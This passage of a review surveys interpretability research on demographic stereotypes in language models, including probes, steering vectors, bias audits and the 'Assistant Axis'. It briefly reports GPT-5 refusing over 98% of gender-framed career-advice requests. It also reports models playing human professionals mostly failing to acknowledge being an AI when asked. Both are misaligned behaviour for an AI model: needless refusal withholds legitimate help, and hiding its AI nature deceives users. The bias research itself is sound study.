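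Their experiments also show why a baseline is necessary. In conversations about food, drinks and hobbies, the race probe for Gemma 2 9B classified users as Asian 98.8% of the time after six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. But the age probes for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B tended to classify users as children even when the topics were neutral. Without the neutral conversations, a researcher could have mistaken this tendency for a stereotype.

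### What a model infers from a user's job

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) applied the method to jobs in four open models: Magistral 24B (French), Qwen3 14B (Chinese), and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2 1B (both American). Their training set had 2,500 short dialogues in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and 500 ordinary questions that gave no such information. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages.

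Every dialogue also mentioned someone unlike the user, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Because of these distractors, a probe had to learn whom the word "rich" described, not just detect the word. The probes still reached an average AUC of at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo. They also worked when users only implied their gender, such as by mentioning that they were fathers.

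Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then gave the models 25 messages for each of 50 occupations, with no other demographic information, and compared the probes' readings with US labour statistics. They also used a survey in which 398 Americans had placed jobs, sports, foods and other items on scales of gender, race and class. The table gives the rank correlations with the labour statistics and, for gender, the share of job pairs that the probe and the survey ranked in the same order.

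| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage | Job pairs in the same order as the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 | 85.1% |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 | 97.9% |

All three models clearly encode a link between jobs and gender. The link with class is weaker than the link with gender in all three, but only slightly so in GPT-OSS compared with the other two. For race, GPT-OSS put 80.6% of job pairs in the same order as the survey, while Qwen and Magistral did so for only 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

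A rank correlation shows that a model puts jobs in roughly the right order, but not whether it exaggerates the differences between them. A model that treated every nurse as certainly a woman and every engineer as certainly a man could score as well as one whose estimates matched the true percentages. The survey covered only eleven jobs, too few for a regression like the one Garg and colleagues used to separate stereotypes from employment figures. The wording of the test messages may also have raised the correlation. One of them reads "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children", so the probe could have responded to the meals and the children as well as to the job. Repeating the test with bare job titles would show whether the job alone produces the result.

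The models probably learned these links from their training text. OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled about a thousand passages for each job and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations. Showing that the text caused the readings would require changing the text and retraining the model.

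All of these probes measure how the model represents the user. If a user says "I'm a nurse" and the probe outputs "woman", the model has inferred the user's gender from their job. This isn't evidence of how the model represents itself, and the distractors train the probe to ignore everyone except the user. Role vectors, which average a model's activations while it plays a role, are better suited to studying the Assistant.

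### From readings to behaviour

To check that the directions affect output, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added them to the activations while the models answered questions about the user. Steering along the race direction changed whether the models guessed that the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. Steering along the gender direction changed whether they guessed that the user's first name was Luna or Max. These are easy tests because they require the model to guess the user's background. Giving advice is a harder test because a good answer need not depend on gender.

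For that test, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS had to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one for a user, across 200 such pairs. Some users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", and GPT-5 refused over 98% of these requests, asking for more context instead. For other users, the model's instructions listed a sport they played, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation, and GPT-5 answered their requests.

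When the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. For sports associated with women, the figure is 62.5%, but the paper defines it in two ways. The main text describes it as the share of male jobs, which would mean the sport shifted the advice by about 20 percentage points. The figure caption and methods section describe it as the share of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean GPT-5 recommended the female job 62.5% of the time and the male job 37.5%, a shift of about 45 points. The caption's version seems more likely. When users told GPT-OSS their gender, the figures were 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women. If both were shares of male jobs, stating one's gender would have made almost no difference, which would hardly support the paper's conclusion that the models stereotype.

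Either way, the sport changed GPT-5's advice, but perhaps not because of gender. A person's sport is also evidence of their strength and appetite for risk, which a human careers adviser might consider too. Researchers can access GPT-OSS's activations, so they could remove the gender direction, leave the sport in the prompt, and see whether the advice still differed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not do this. Their experiment with names avoids most of the problem, since a first name reveals little about strength. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female names as to users with male names, and suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male names.

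Even when a probe gives a strong reading, the model's answer may not match it. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations, users sometimes asked the model directly what race or gender they were, and no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found a sharper mismatch. Given a picture of a florist whose face was hidden, models leaned toward "female" in their early layers but guessed that the florist was male, even while acknowledging the stereotype that florists are women.

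Questions about a user's race show a similar gap. The probe for Magistral distinguished typically Black surnames from typically White ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.984). But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to infer users' race, identified Black users 99.3% of the time if they had stated their race and at most 35.6% of the time from their names. The two results come from different models, and they also measure different things. AUC can be high as long as Black surnames usually score higher than White ones, even if the difference is slight and the model never identifies the user as Black.

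Steering also has a weakness, which Fuentes and Mueller (2026) demonstrate but do not discuss at length in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They built an expertise direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by self-described beginners, then used it to steer three models screening 111 applicants for an IT job. Adding the direction raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Subtracting it also lowered Llama 3 8B's rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

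The applicants Llama rejected often had higher expertise readings than the ones it accepted. Steering along the expertise direction could change Llama's decisions, but without steering, Llama apparently did not use that direction to choose between applicants. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output. To learn whether it normally does, a researcher has to compare unsteered cases or remove the direction.

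Fuentes and Mueller also measured whether a user's background changed the model's estimate of their expertise. In Gemma 2 2B, expertise readings were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, but the difficulty of the answers barely changed. According to the caption for these results, the differences by race and gender were not significant. The evidence on income is firmer because both the expertise readings and the difficulty of the answers changed with income.

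### White-box sensitivity auditing

An ordinary audit changes the input, for example by submitting the same loan application for a man and for a woman, and compares the decisions. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) leave gender out of the application and instead change the model's internal representation of gender. "White-box" means the auditor can see and alter the model's internal workings.

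Their gender vector comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to illustrate gender stereotypes. Following a recipe from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, they ask the model which gender each sentence indicates and give the sentence a score, $s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$. Sentences with scores close to zero count as neutral, and their average activation is $\bar{h}_o$. For the sentences that the model considers female, they then compute

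$$v_F=\frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x-\bar{h}_o)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

where $h_x$ is the activation for sentence $x$. Sentences that the model finds more clearly female therefore count for more. The same calculation on the male sentences gives $v_M$. After scaling both to length 1, they subtract $v_M$ from $v_F$ and choose the layer where the result best separates the two groups. They build the race vector in the same way from texts in African American Language, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in the standard English of White Americans.

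During the audit, they remove whatever gender signal an application already carries and add a chosen amount of their own:

$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat{v}+\lambda v$$

Here $\rho$ is the existing signal along the gender direction, measured from the neutral average, $\hat{v}$ is the gender vector scaled to length 1, and $v$ is the same vector scaled to a standard strength. The auditors vary $\lambda$ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and plot the model's decision against $\lambda$. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. A slope of zero means the decision does not depend on the vector.

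Cyberey and colleagues tested general and specialised models on four tasks: convicting and sentencing a defendant based on a single utterance, rating credit risk, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. Both kinds of audit found little bias in admissions and medicine, so steering does not produce bias in every task. The credit results were different, and the table shows how much more likely the models were to predict bad credit for women than for men, in percentage points.

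| Model | Gender stated | Names given almost only to one sex | Vector from ChatGPT's sentences | Vector from human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

A negative figure means that the model rated women as safer borrowers. Changing only the stated gender would have shown almost no bias in Llama and a bias against women in Fin-Llama3. Steering and the names each showed a bias in favour of women in both models. In a fourth model, Qwen2.5 7B, steering showed no more bias than stating the gender did.

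The results with names are the best evidence that steering detects something real, since a bank's model would receive names in practice. But the agreement depends on the most extreme names. When Cyberey and colleagues included all names that are at least 90% male or female, Llama's figure shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Names that parents give to only one sex may differ from the others in ways besides gender, such as ethnicity. The size of a steering score also depends on how far the auditor steers, and ChatGPT's sentences set that scale. A real application may never carry such a strong signal, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

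The results of prompting and steering differed most clearly for race. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 percentage points. When the auditors steered toward "Black" instead, all four convicted more often. Perhaps the models were trained to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and steering bypasses that training. The sizes of the steering effects are less certain. Saul-7B, a model for legal work, scored 19.66 with the dialect vector but only 4.62 with one built from texts about racial identity.

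### Is it gender or warmth?

The bias in favour of women may partly be a bias in favour of kindness. ChatGPT's sentences describe people with adjectives that stereotypically fit women or men. In half of them, the 2025 paper replaced words that define gender, such as pronouns, with neutral ones, leaving the adjectives as the main clue to gender. If women in these sentences tend to be caring and considerate, the vector will point partly toward kindness. Steering toward "female" would then make a borrower seem kinder, and a lender might consider a kind person of either sex more likely to repay.

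Cyberey and colleagues deliberately include such associations because a model can discriminate through them. That makes sense for an audit of lending. It would be a serious flaw in a test of the Assistant, whose developers train it to be warm, because a vector that mixes gender with warmth could make any friendly chatbot look female.

There is some evidence that the vector captures gender. First names carry no information about character, and their positions along the vector correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among children given each name. The vector built from human-written texts also pointed in almost the same direction (cosines of 0.86 to 0.97). However, those texts may describe women and men in different tones too. Even a small difference between vectors can matter, since Ministral's two vectors had a cosine of 0.89 but gave scores of −2.36 and −0.93. Cyberey and colleagues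 checked that steering barely changed the influence of credit history, savings and similar facts. The applications contain no measure of warmth, so that check could not detect this problem.

A gender vector can carry other traits. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers built a vector from the difference between prompts in a style associated with women and prompts in one associated with men. Adding a moderate amount of it made the model hedge more, with phrases like "I'm not sure".

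The best way to separate gender from warmth is to vary them independently, as García-Ael and colleagues did with gender and occupation. A researcher would write matching sentences about warm women, cold women, warm men and cold men, and average the activations for each group:

$$g=\tfrac12\left[(\bar a_{\text{warm woman}}-\bar a_{\text{warm man}})+(\bar a_{\text{cold woman}}-\bar a_{\text{cold man}})\right]$$

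$$m=\tfrac12\left[(\bar a_{\text{warm woman}}-\bar a_{\text{cold woman}})+(\bar a_{\text{warm man}}-\bar a_{\text{cold man}})\right]$$

Warmth is equally common among the women and the men in these sentences, so the text no longer causes the gender vector $g$ and the warmth vector $m$ to overlap. Any remaining overlap comes from the model and is evidence of a stereotype. ChatGPT's sentences are already labeled as fitting or contradicting the stereotype, which would make a balanced set easier to assemble.

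The researcher could then repeat the credit test with each vector at the same strength. If $m$ alone lowers the predicted risk as much as the original gender vector did, warmth could explain the result. To test gender without warmth, one subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $m$:

$$g_{\perp}=g-\frac{g\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

If steering with $g_{\perp}$ still changes the decision, warmth is a less likely explanation. Competence and status need the same test, since a vector that makes someone seem more male might also make them seem more senior. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

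Subtraction may not separate the traits completely. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to use it to separate warmth from sycophancy. Steering a model away from sycophancy still made it less warm, because subtraction removes only the overlap along a single line. The researcher should also ask the steered model to rate the borrower's warmth. If the rating changes along with the credit decision, the separation has failed.

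### Stereotypes in single features and neurons

A direction built from averages can mix several traits, so some researchers look for smaller units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to break the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, only a few hundred of which are active at a time. One feature responds to text about gender imbalances in professions. Claude normally completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with a mixture of "she" and "he". When the researchers fixed the feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote only "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. This is a single example at an unnaturally high setting, and the feature seems to represent the topic of gender bias rather than a belief about nurses.

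Searches for individual "bias neurons" are harder to interpret. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) compared how strongly neurons respond to stereotyped sentences and to other sentences. For one neuron, linked to professions and the word "gentlemen", the ratio between the two responses was more than 700,000, but this could simply mean that the neuron hardly responded to the other sentences, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. More of the top 200 neurons were linked to professions than to gender, but the test also had 810 examples about professions and only 255 about gender.

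Switching off the neurons behind a stereotype can also damage what the model knows. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared stereotypes, such as using "she" for a nurse, with facts about language, such as using "she" for a sister. For each kind of question, the study found the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the connections for inferring gender from stereotypes were enough to reproduce all of its performance at inferring gender from pronouns. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also made the models much worse at the facts. This would look like an improvement on some bias tests, because a model that can't tell which pronoun to use for anyone no longer favours "she" for a nurse.

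### Removing a demographic direction

Removing a direction from a model's activations is less drastic than disabling neurons, and it can show whether the model was relying on that direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with models screening real CVs for IT jobs, varying the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the four open models they tested showed less than 2% bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, brought the bias back. In Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 2% to 11%.

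The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. It remained in three commercial models after Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases about diversity from the company description. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning, even when changing the name on a CV had reversed the decision.

They computed race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial scenarios. Setting the signal along a direction to zero made some models unusable, so they set it to the midpoint between the two groups instead. If $u$ is the direction at length 1 and $b$ is the midpoint, then at every layer and every word fragment

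$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$$

This makes the signal the same for every candidate and leaves everything else in the activations alone. The bias fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also fell when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from text with more direct clues. Most models lost little general knowledge. Scores on a standard exam fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

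This is better evidence than steering that the models use the signal, because nobody pushed them toward either group. The bias was present in ordinary operation, and removing the signal removed most of it. Other attempts have had less success. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models toward the "no information" category to make them neutral about users, answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Adding a fixed amount of a vector can overshoot, whereas the midpoint method adjusts to each activation.

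*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a related method for removing stereotypes about jobs while keeping facts about gender. It gives each profession a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber" has a strongly male stereotype score, while "waiter" has a high factual score because the word itself refers to a man. In two of three Llama models, the method did more than the alternatives to improve accuracy at identifying which worker a pronoun referred to.

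Karvonen and Marks aimed only to make decisions fair, and they note that their models may still associate nurses with caregiving. A model treated this way might stop preferring Mary to John for a nursing job but still write both of them references that praise their kindness more than their skill.

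## Finding where the assistant lies among other roles inside the model

To find out how a model represents the Assistant rather than its users, researchers have to compare the model's activations when it speaks as the Assistant with its activations when it speaks as someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with 275 roles in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found which roles the Assistant resembles but did not measure whether it leans toward a gender, class or culture, which would take one further step.

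### How to build a role vector

Lu and colleagues drew up their list of roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editors, engineers and consultants to ghosts, oracles and swarms. Claude also wrote five system prompts (instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts) for each role. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters. To record the default Assistant, the researchers asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with one that told the model to behave normally.

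A chatbot does not always play the role it is given. Qwen, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. Lu and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge whether each answer played the role fully, partly (as an AI with some of the role's attributes) or not at all. They discarded the answers that did not play the role and kept the full and partial ones separate. They then averaged the activations at the chatbot's middle layer over the text of the answers to get a role vector, requiring at least ten usable answers for each vector.

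Such a vector might reflect the role's subject matter more than who is talking. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) checked this in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, using six occupations and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For every question, they subtracted the model's activations when it answered without a role, which removes much of the question's subject matter. They extracted each vector 30 times and got nearly the same one each time, with cosines of about 0.90 to 0.98. A corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much the same things, yet their vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama.

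Between 36% and 84% of the squared length of each occupation's vector lay along a single direction that all six occupations shared. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not identify what this direction represents. It may be the difference between playing any role and being the Assistant. A researcher who compared two raw vectors could mistake this shared component for a resemblance between the jobs.

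The Assistant also keeps many of its internal features when it plays a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the features of Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story. At the three layers they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the characters it played, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. A role vector for "nurse" therefore describes the Assistant playing a nurse, who may differ from the nurses in the model's fiction. If the Assistant leaned female, the engineers it played might lean slightly female too, and comparing the Assistant with those engineers would understate its own lean.

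### Where the Assistant falls

Each role vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction, or component, along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. For measurements of people's height, arm length and leg length, the first component would be roughly overall size. The components come without labels, so a researcher has to interpret them by looking at which points lie at each end.

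Four components were enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. In all three models, the first component has bards, ghosts and tricksters toward one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants toward the other. The order of the roles along this component is very similar across the models (correlations above 0.92).

The default Assistant lies almost at the professional end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it is 0.03 from the end. On each of the next nine components, it is at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues concluded that the first component measures how much a character resembles the Assistant. To measure this more directly, they subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default Assistant's average activation:

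$$x=\bar a_{\text{Assistant}}-\operatorname{mean}_r v_r$$

They call this direction the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in every model.

Another component, Qwen's third, comes close to a familiar gender stereotype. It runs from caregivers, counselors and healers to hackers, spies and saboteurs, and the Assistant lies well away from both ends. But a middle position on these components does not mean the Assistant is neutral on gender. The analysis finds whatever varies most within a list of roles, and this list contrasted roles such as consultant and ghost rather than women and men. A real gender difference could account for too little of the total variation to appear among the leading components.

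Lu and colleagues also built vectors for 240 character traits, using prompts that encouraged or discouraged each one. The table lists the five roles and five traits closest to the default Assistant in each model.

| Model | Closest roles | Closest traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
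| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

"Generalist" appears in all three lists, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" in two each. The traits differ more. Lu and colleagues describe Gemma's Assistant as emotionally regulated and systematic, Qwen's as thoughtful and inclined to teach, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm. Fiske and colleagues describe stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Gemma's traits are mostly about competence, while several of Llama's are about warmth. Inferring from these traits that Gemma's Assistant is masculine and Llama's feminine would apply the reader's own stereotypes instead of measuring the models'.

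### The same axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues then asked whether post-training creates the Assistant Axis or pretrained models already have it. They took the axis from chat models and used it to steer two pretrained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that had never been trained to be assistants. Because these models only continue text, they gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

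With steering toward the Assistant, the speakers in the continuations were more often therapists, consultants and other people in supportive or professional jobs. The continuations also mentioned agreeable traits more often, such as being friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious. Religious and spiritual purposes became much rarer in both models. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations later, such as being an AI. This supports the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, although it does not show which of those characters' other traits survive post-training.

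The decline in religious purpose is only weak evidence against Scott Alexander's prediction that a helpful assistant should lean Christian, partly because of how Claude sorted the answers. The religious category grouped pastors with psychics, tarot readers and energy healers, so the decline could have happened mostly among the psychics. A therapist who attends church every Sunday would have counted as a mental health worker. Among the answers about traits, "religious" shared a category with "teacher", "mom" and "gamer".

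The decline may also come from the axis itself, which Lu and colleagues built by subtracting the average of a set of roles that included prophets and other mystical characters. Steering toward the Assistant therefore steers away from mysticism, regardless of how the model represents helpful people. The result still counts against the idea that the model's typical helper is a member of the clergy. Testing whether the helper is a Christian would require an axis built only from ordinary human jobs and an opening such as "My religion is".

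### Why resemblance to a therapist is not a gender

Lu and colleagues studied why chatbots slip out of character and did not measure gender, race or class. The Assistant's closeness to a therapist or a consultant does not show whether it shares the stereotypes attached to those roles, because a cosine combines thousands of dimensions into one number. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, and the component of each at right angles to the other is almost a third of its length. The Assistant could share a therapist's patience and professional manner without sharing the gender that the model associates with therapists.

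The roles near the Assistant are also a mixed group. For another experiment, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that ranked close to the Assistant across the three models. They included secretaries, psychologists and nutritionists, but also judges, engineers and economists, so someone could make the Assistant look feminine or masculine by choosing which roles to cite.

That experiment also produced names that may reflect gender stereotypes. The researchers told each model to play one of the 50 roles, steered it away from the Assistant, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Qwen's secretary gave its name as Qwen without steering, but as Evelyn Carter when steered. Qwen's debugger was called Alex Carter, and Gemma's psychologist Dr. Evelyn Veritas. Llama's planner was Ethan Thompson even without steering. Lu and colleagues printed these answers as illustrations and did not count how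 often each role received a woman's name. Counting would be easy and would show whether the models use gender stereotypes when they play human roles, but it would reveal little about the default Assistant.

### The projection test

A more direct test would measure the Assistant's position along a gender direction, from women to men, and compare it with the positions of nearby roles. No published study appears to have done this with role vectors, although the methods needed already exist.

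The gender direction has to represent the speaker's gender, not the user's, so the researcher would tell the model to answer the 240 questions as a female accountant, then as a male accountant, and do the same for many other jobs. Subtracting the men's average activation from the women's cancels out the jobs and leaves a gender direction. If each gender includes equally many warm and cold characters, as before, the researcher can also compute a separate warmth direction. The gender direction should then distinguish women from men in jobs that weren't used to compute it.

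Next, the researcher scales the gender direction to length 1, calls it $\hat g$, and projects every role vector and the default Assistant onto it:

$$s_r=(v_r-c)\cdot\hat g$$

Here $c$ is the midpoint between the average woman and the average man. A positive reading means that the role lies toward women and a negative one that it lies toward men. To keep a character's warmth from counting as femininity, the researcher also scales the warmth direction $\hat w$ to length 1 and subtracts the overlap:

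$$s'_r=s_r-(\hat g\cdot\hat w)\,(v_r-c)\cdot\hat w$$

The table works through an example with invented numbers, in which the two directions have a cosine of 0.4.

| Role | Gender reading | Warmth reading | Gender reading without warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Nurse | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Consultant | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Judge | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Engineer | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
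| Default Assistant | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

In this invented model, the Assistant at first seems more than half as feminine as a nurse. Warmth accounts for 0.4 of its 0.5 score, and the remaining 0.1 puts it closer to the consultant. The secretary and the nurse still lean clearly toward women after adjusting for warmth. The jobs carry a gender stereotype, but the Assistant looks feminine mainly because it is friendly and the model associates friendliness with women.

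### Is the reading larger than chance?

Even a reading of +0.1 needs a baseline. Random directions make a poor one, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything. Readings along it would be close to zero, so any meaningful direction would seem strong by comparison.

For a stricter comparison, the researcher randomly divides the same characters into two groups, each with equal numbers of women and men and of warm and cold characters, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Repeating this 1,000 times produces 1,000 directions that reflect real differences between characters but are not systematically related to gender. Suppose the Assistant lies at least 0.1 from the midpoint along 380 of these directions, while the secretary lies at least 0.6 from it along only six. Chance could easily explain the Assistant's position on the gender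 direction, but not the secretary's.

This check matters more for the Assistant than for most roles because the Assistant is so unlike the characters that define the gender direction. Suppose it lies 10 units from the midpoint, mostly because it is an AI, while the average woman lies 1 unit away. If the estimated gender direction is wrong by just three degrees, the Assistant's reading could shift by $10\sin 3^\circ\approx0.5$, half the distance from the midpoint to the average woman. Recomputing the direction from different subsets of characters would show how stable the reading is. It would also help to measure robots and other artificial characters. If they all lean toward women by the same amount, the Assistant's lean comes from how the model represents machines in general, or from an error in the direction, and not from human secretaries.

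### Repeating the test across layers and models

Lu and colleagues analysed the middle layer, which may not be where a model represents gender most clearly. In *Micro-experiment*, an informal study of a small Gemma model with 26 layers, most of the features for maleness and femaleness were in the last four to six layers. For word associations in Llama 3 8B, however, Bai and colleagues found that the middle layers matched the model's answers best. Researchers should therefore report results for every layer, since reporting only the layer with the largest reading would exaggerate the result.

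The type of conversation also matters. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas and found that the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the AI's own awareness. An Assistant that looks gender-neutral while fixing a program might lean toward women while comforting someone, so the test should cover both kinds of conversation.

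Running this test on one model before and after post-training would show when a lean appears. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* gives a reason to expect a change. It compared the pretrained OLMo 3 7B with versions from three successive post-training stages by having each write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first stage's training text, a gap the paper describes as too small to explain the shift. These workers are fictional, and the Assistant's own representation may not have changed in the same way. Researchers could check, because OLMo's developers release the model from every stage.

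A clear female reading would show only that the model encodes a link between the Assistant and women. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that a model's representation of a role can have little effect on its behaviour. Adding a role vector to Qwen raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by up to 22.8 percentage points. In Llama, whose vectors were also stable and distinct, the gain was at most 7 points and was indistinguishable from zero at two of three settings. To test whether the link affects behaviour, a researcher would have to remove the Assistant's gender signal and see whether the Assistant then described itself or treated users differently.

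### Related tests of gender, politics and culture

The closest existing test of gender concerns image generators. *SCALEX* (2025) compares a generator's internal vector for a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", with its vectors for a male and a female doctor. Chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to the male version, while teachers were more balanced. The generator also drew the fewest women for the professions closest to the male version. This suggests that the distances reflect something the generator uses, but the evidence is about people in pictures, not a character the generator plays.

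*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) measures how strongly a language model's activations point toward each political party when the model takes on personas with different backgrounds, and compares the results with surveys of real voters. This method would be close to the projection test if it used genders or social classes instead of parties and included the default Assistant among the personas.

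The closest work on culture compares languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two independent English axes had a cosine of 0.969, and two independent Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages.

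But this probably has more to do with how well the model knows each language than with culture. The axes were more similar to the English one in languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.774), which suggests that the model has learned a less distinct Assistant in languages it knows less well. It also played roles less convincingly in those languages. Chinese is the exception. Its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though Chinese text is plentiful and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may put more weight on following rules, perhaps because of how the model handles politically sensitive topics in Chinese. That difference could be cultural, or the developer could have trained it in.

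To separate culture from language, a researcher could keep every conversation in English and vary only the character's nationality or religion. A direction computed from matched Christian and non-religious characters in the same jobs would test Alexander's prediction far more directly than the pretrained models' statements of purpose do. To isolate status, the researcher could compare characters within one line of work, such as a head chef and a kitchen porter, because comparing a surgeon with a secretary would mix rank with gender. The Assistant could resemble the head chef in expertise and the porter in readiness to take orders, so the researcher should measure competence and deference along separate directions.

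## Auditing what a model writes in and about professional roles

A model can link nursing with women internally without the link affecting anything it writes. An output audit tests for that effect. The researcher gives the model the same task many times, changes only the role in the prompt, and compares the answers. If the answers differ and only the role could have caused the difference, the model is using what it associates with that role. An audit requires no access to activations, so outsiders can test commercial models as well as open ones.

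### Designing the audit

Prompts about two jobs often differ in more than the job. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) had 16 open models play human professionals, then asked how they had acquired their expertise. In their first answers, the models acknowledged being an AI 35.4% of the time as a financial advisor but only 3.8% of the time as a neurosurgeon. The neurosurgeon's prompt described someone "renowned" with 25 years' experience at top medical centers, while the advisor's described someone who had helped hundreds of clients. Diep points out that the difference could come from the profession or from the more impressive biography. To compare the professions alone, a researcher would have to give both characters the same experience and reputation.

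The audit also needs a baseline with no role. Diep used an empty system prompt and one that called the model an AI assistant. With either one, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. So the professional prompts caused the drop, but perhaps any human character would have done the same. An irrelevant persona, such as a stamp collector, helps test this. If a model writes more warmly as a nurse than with no role, but equally warmly when playing a stamp collector, the nursing role doesn't explain the added warmth.

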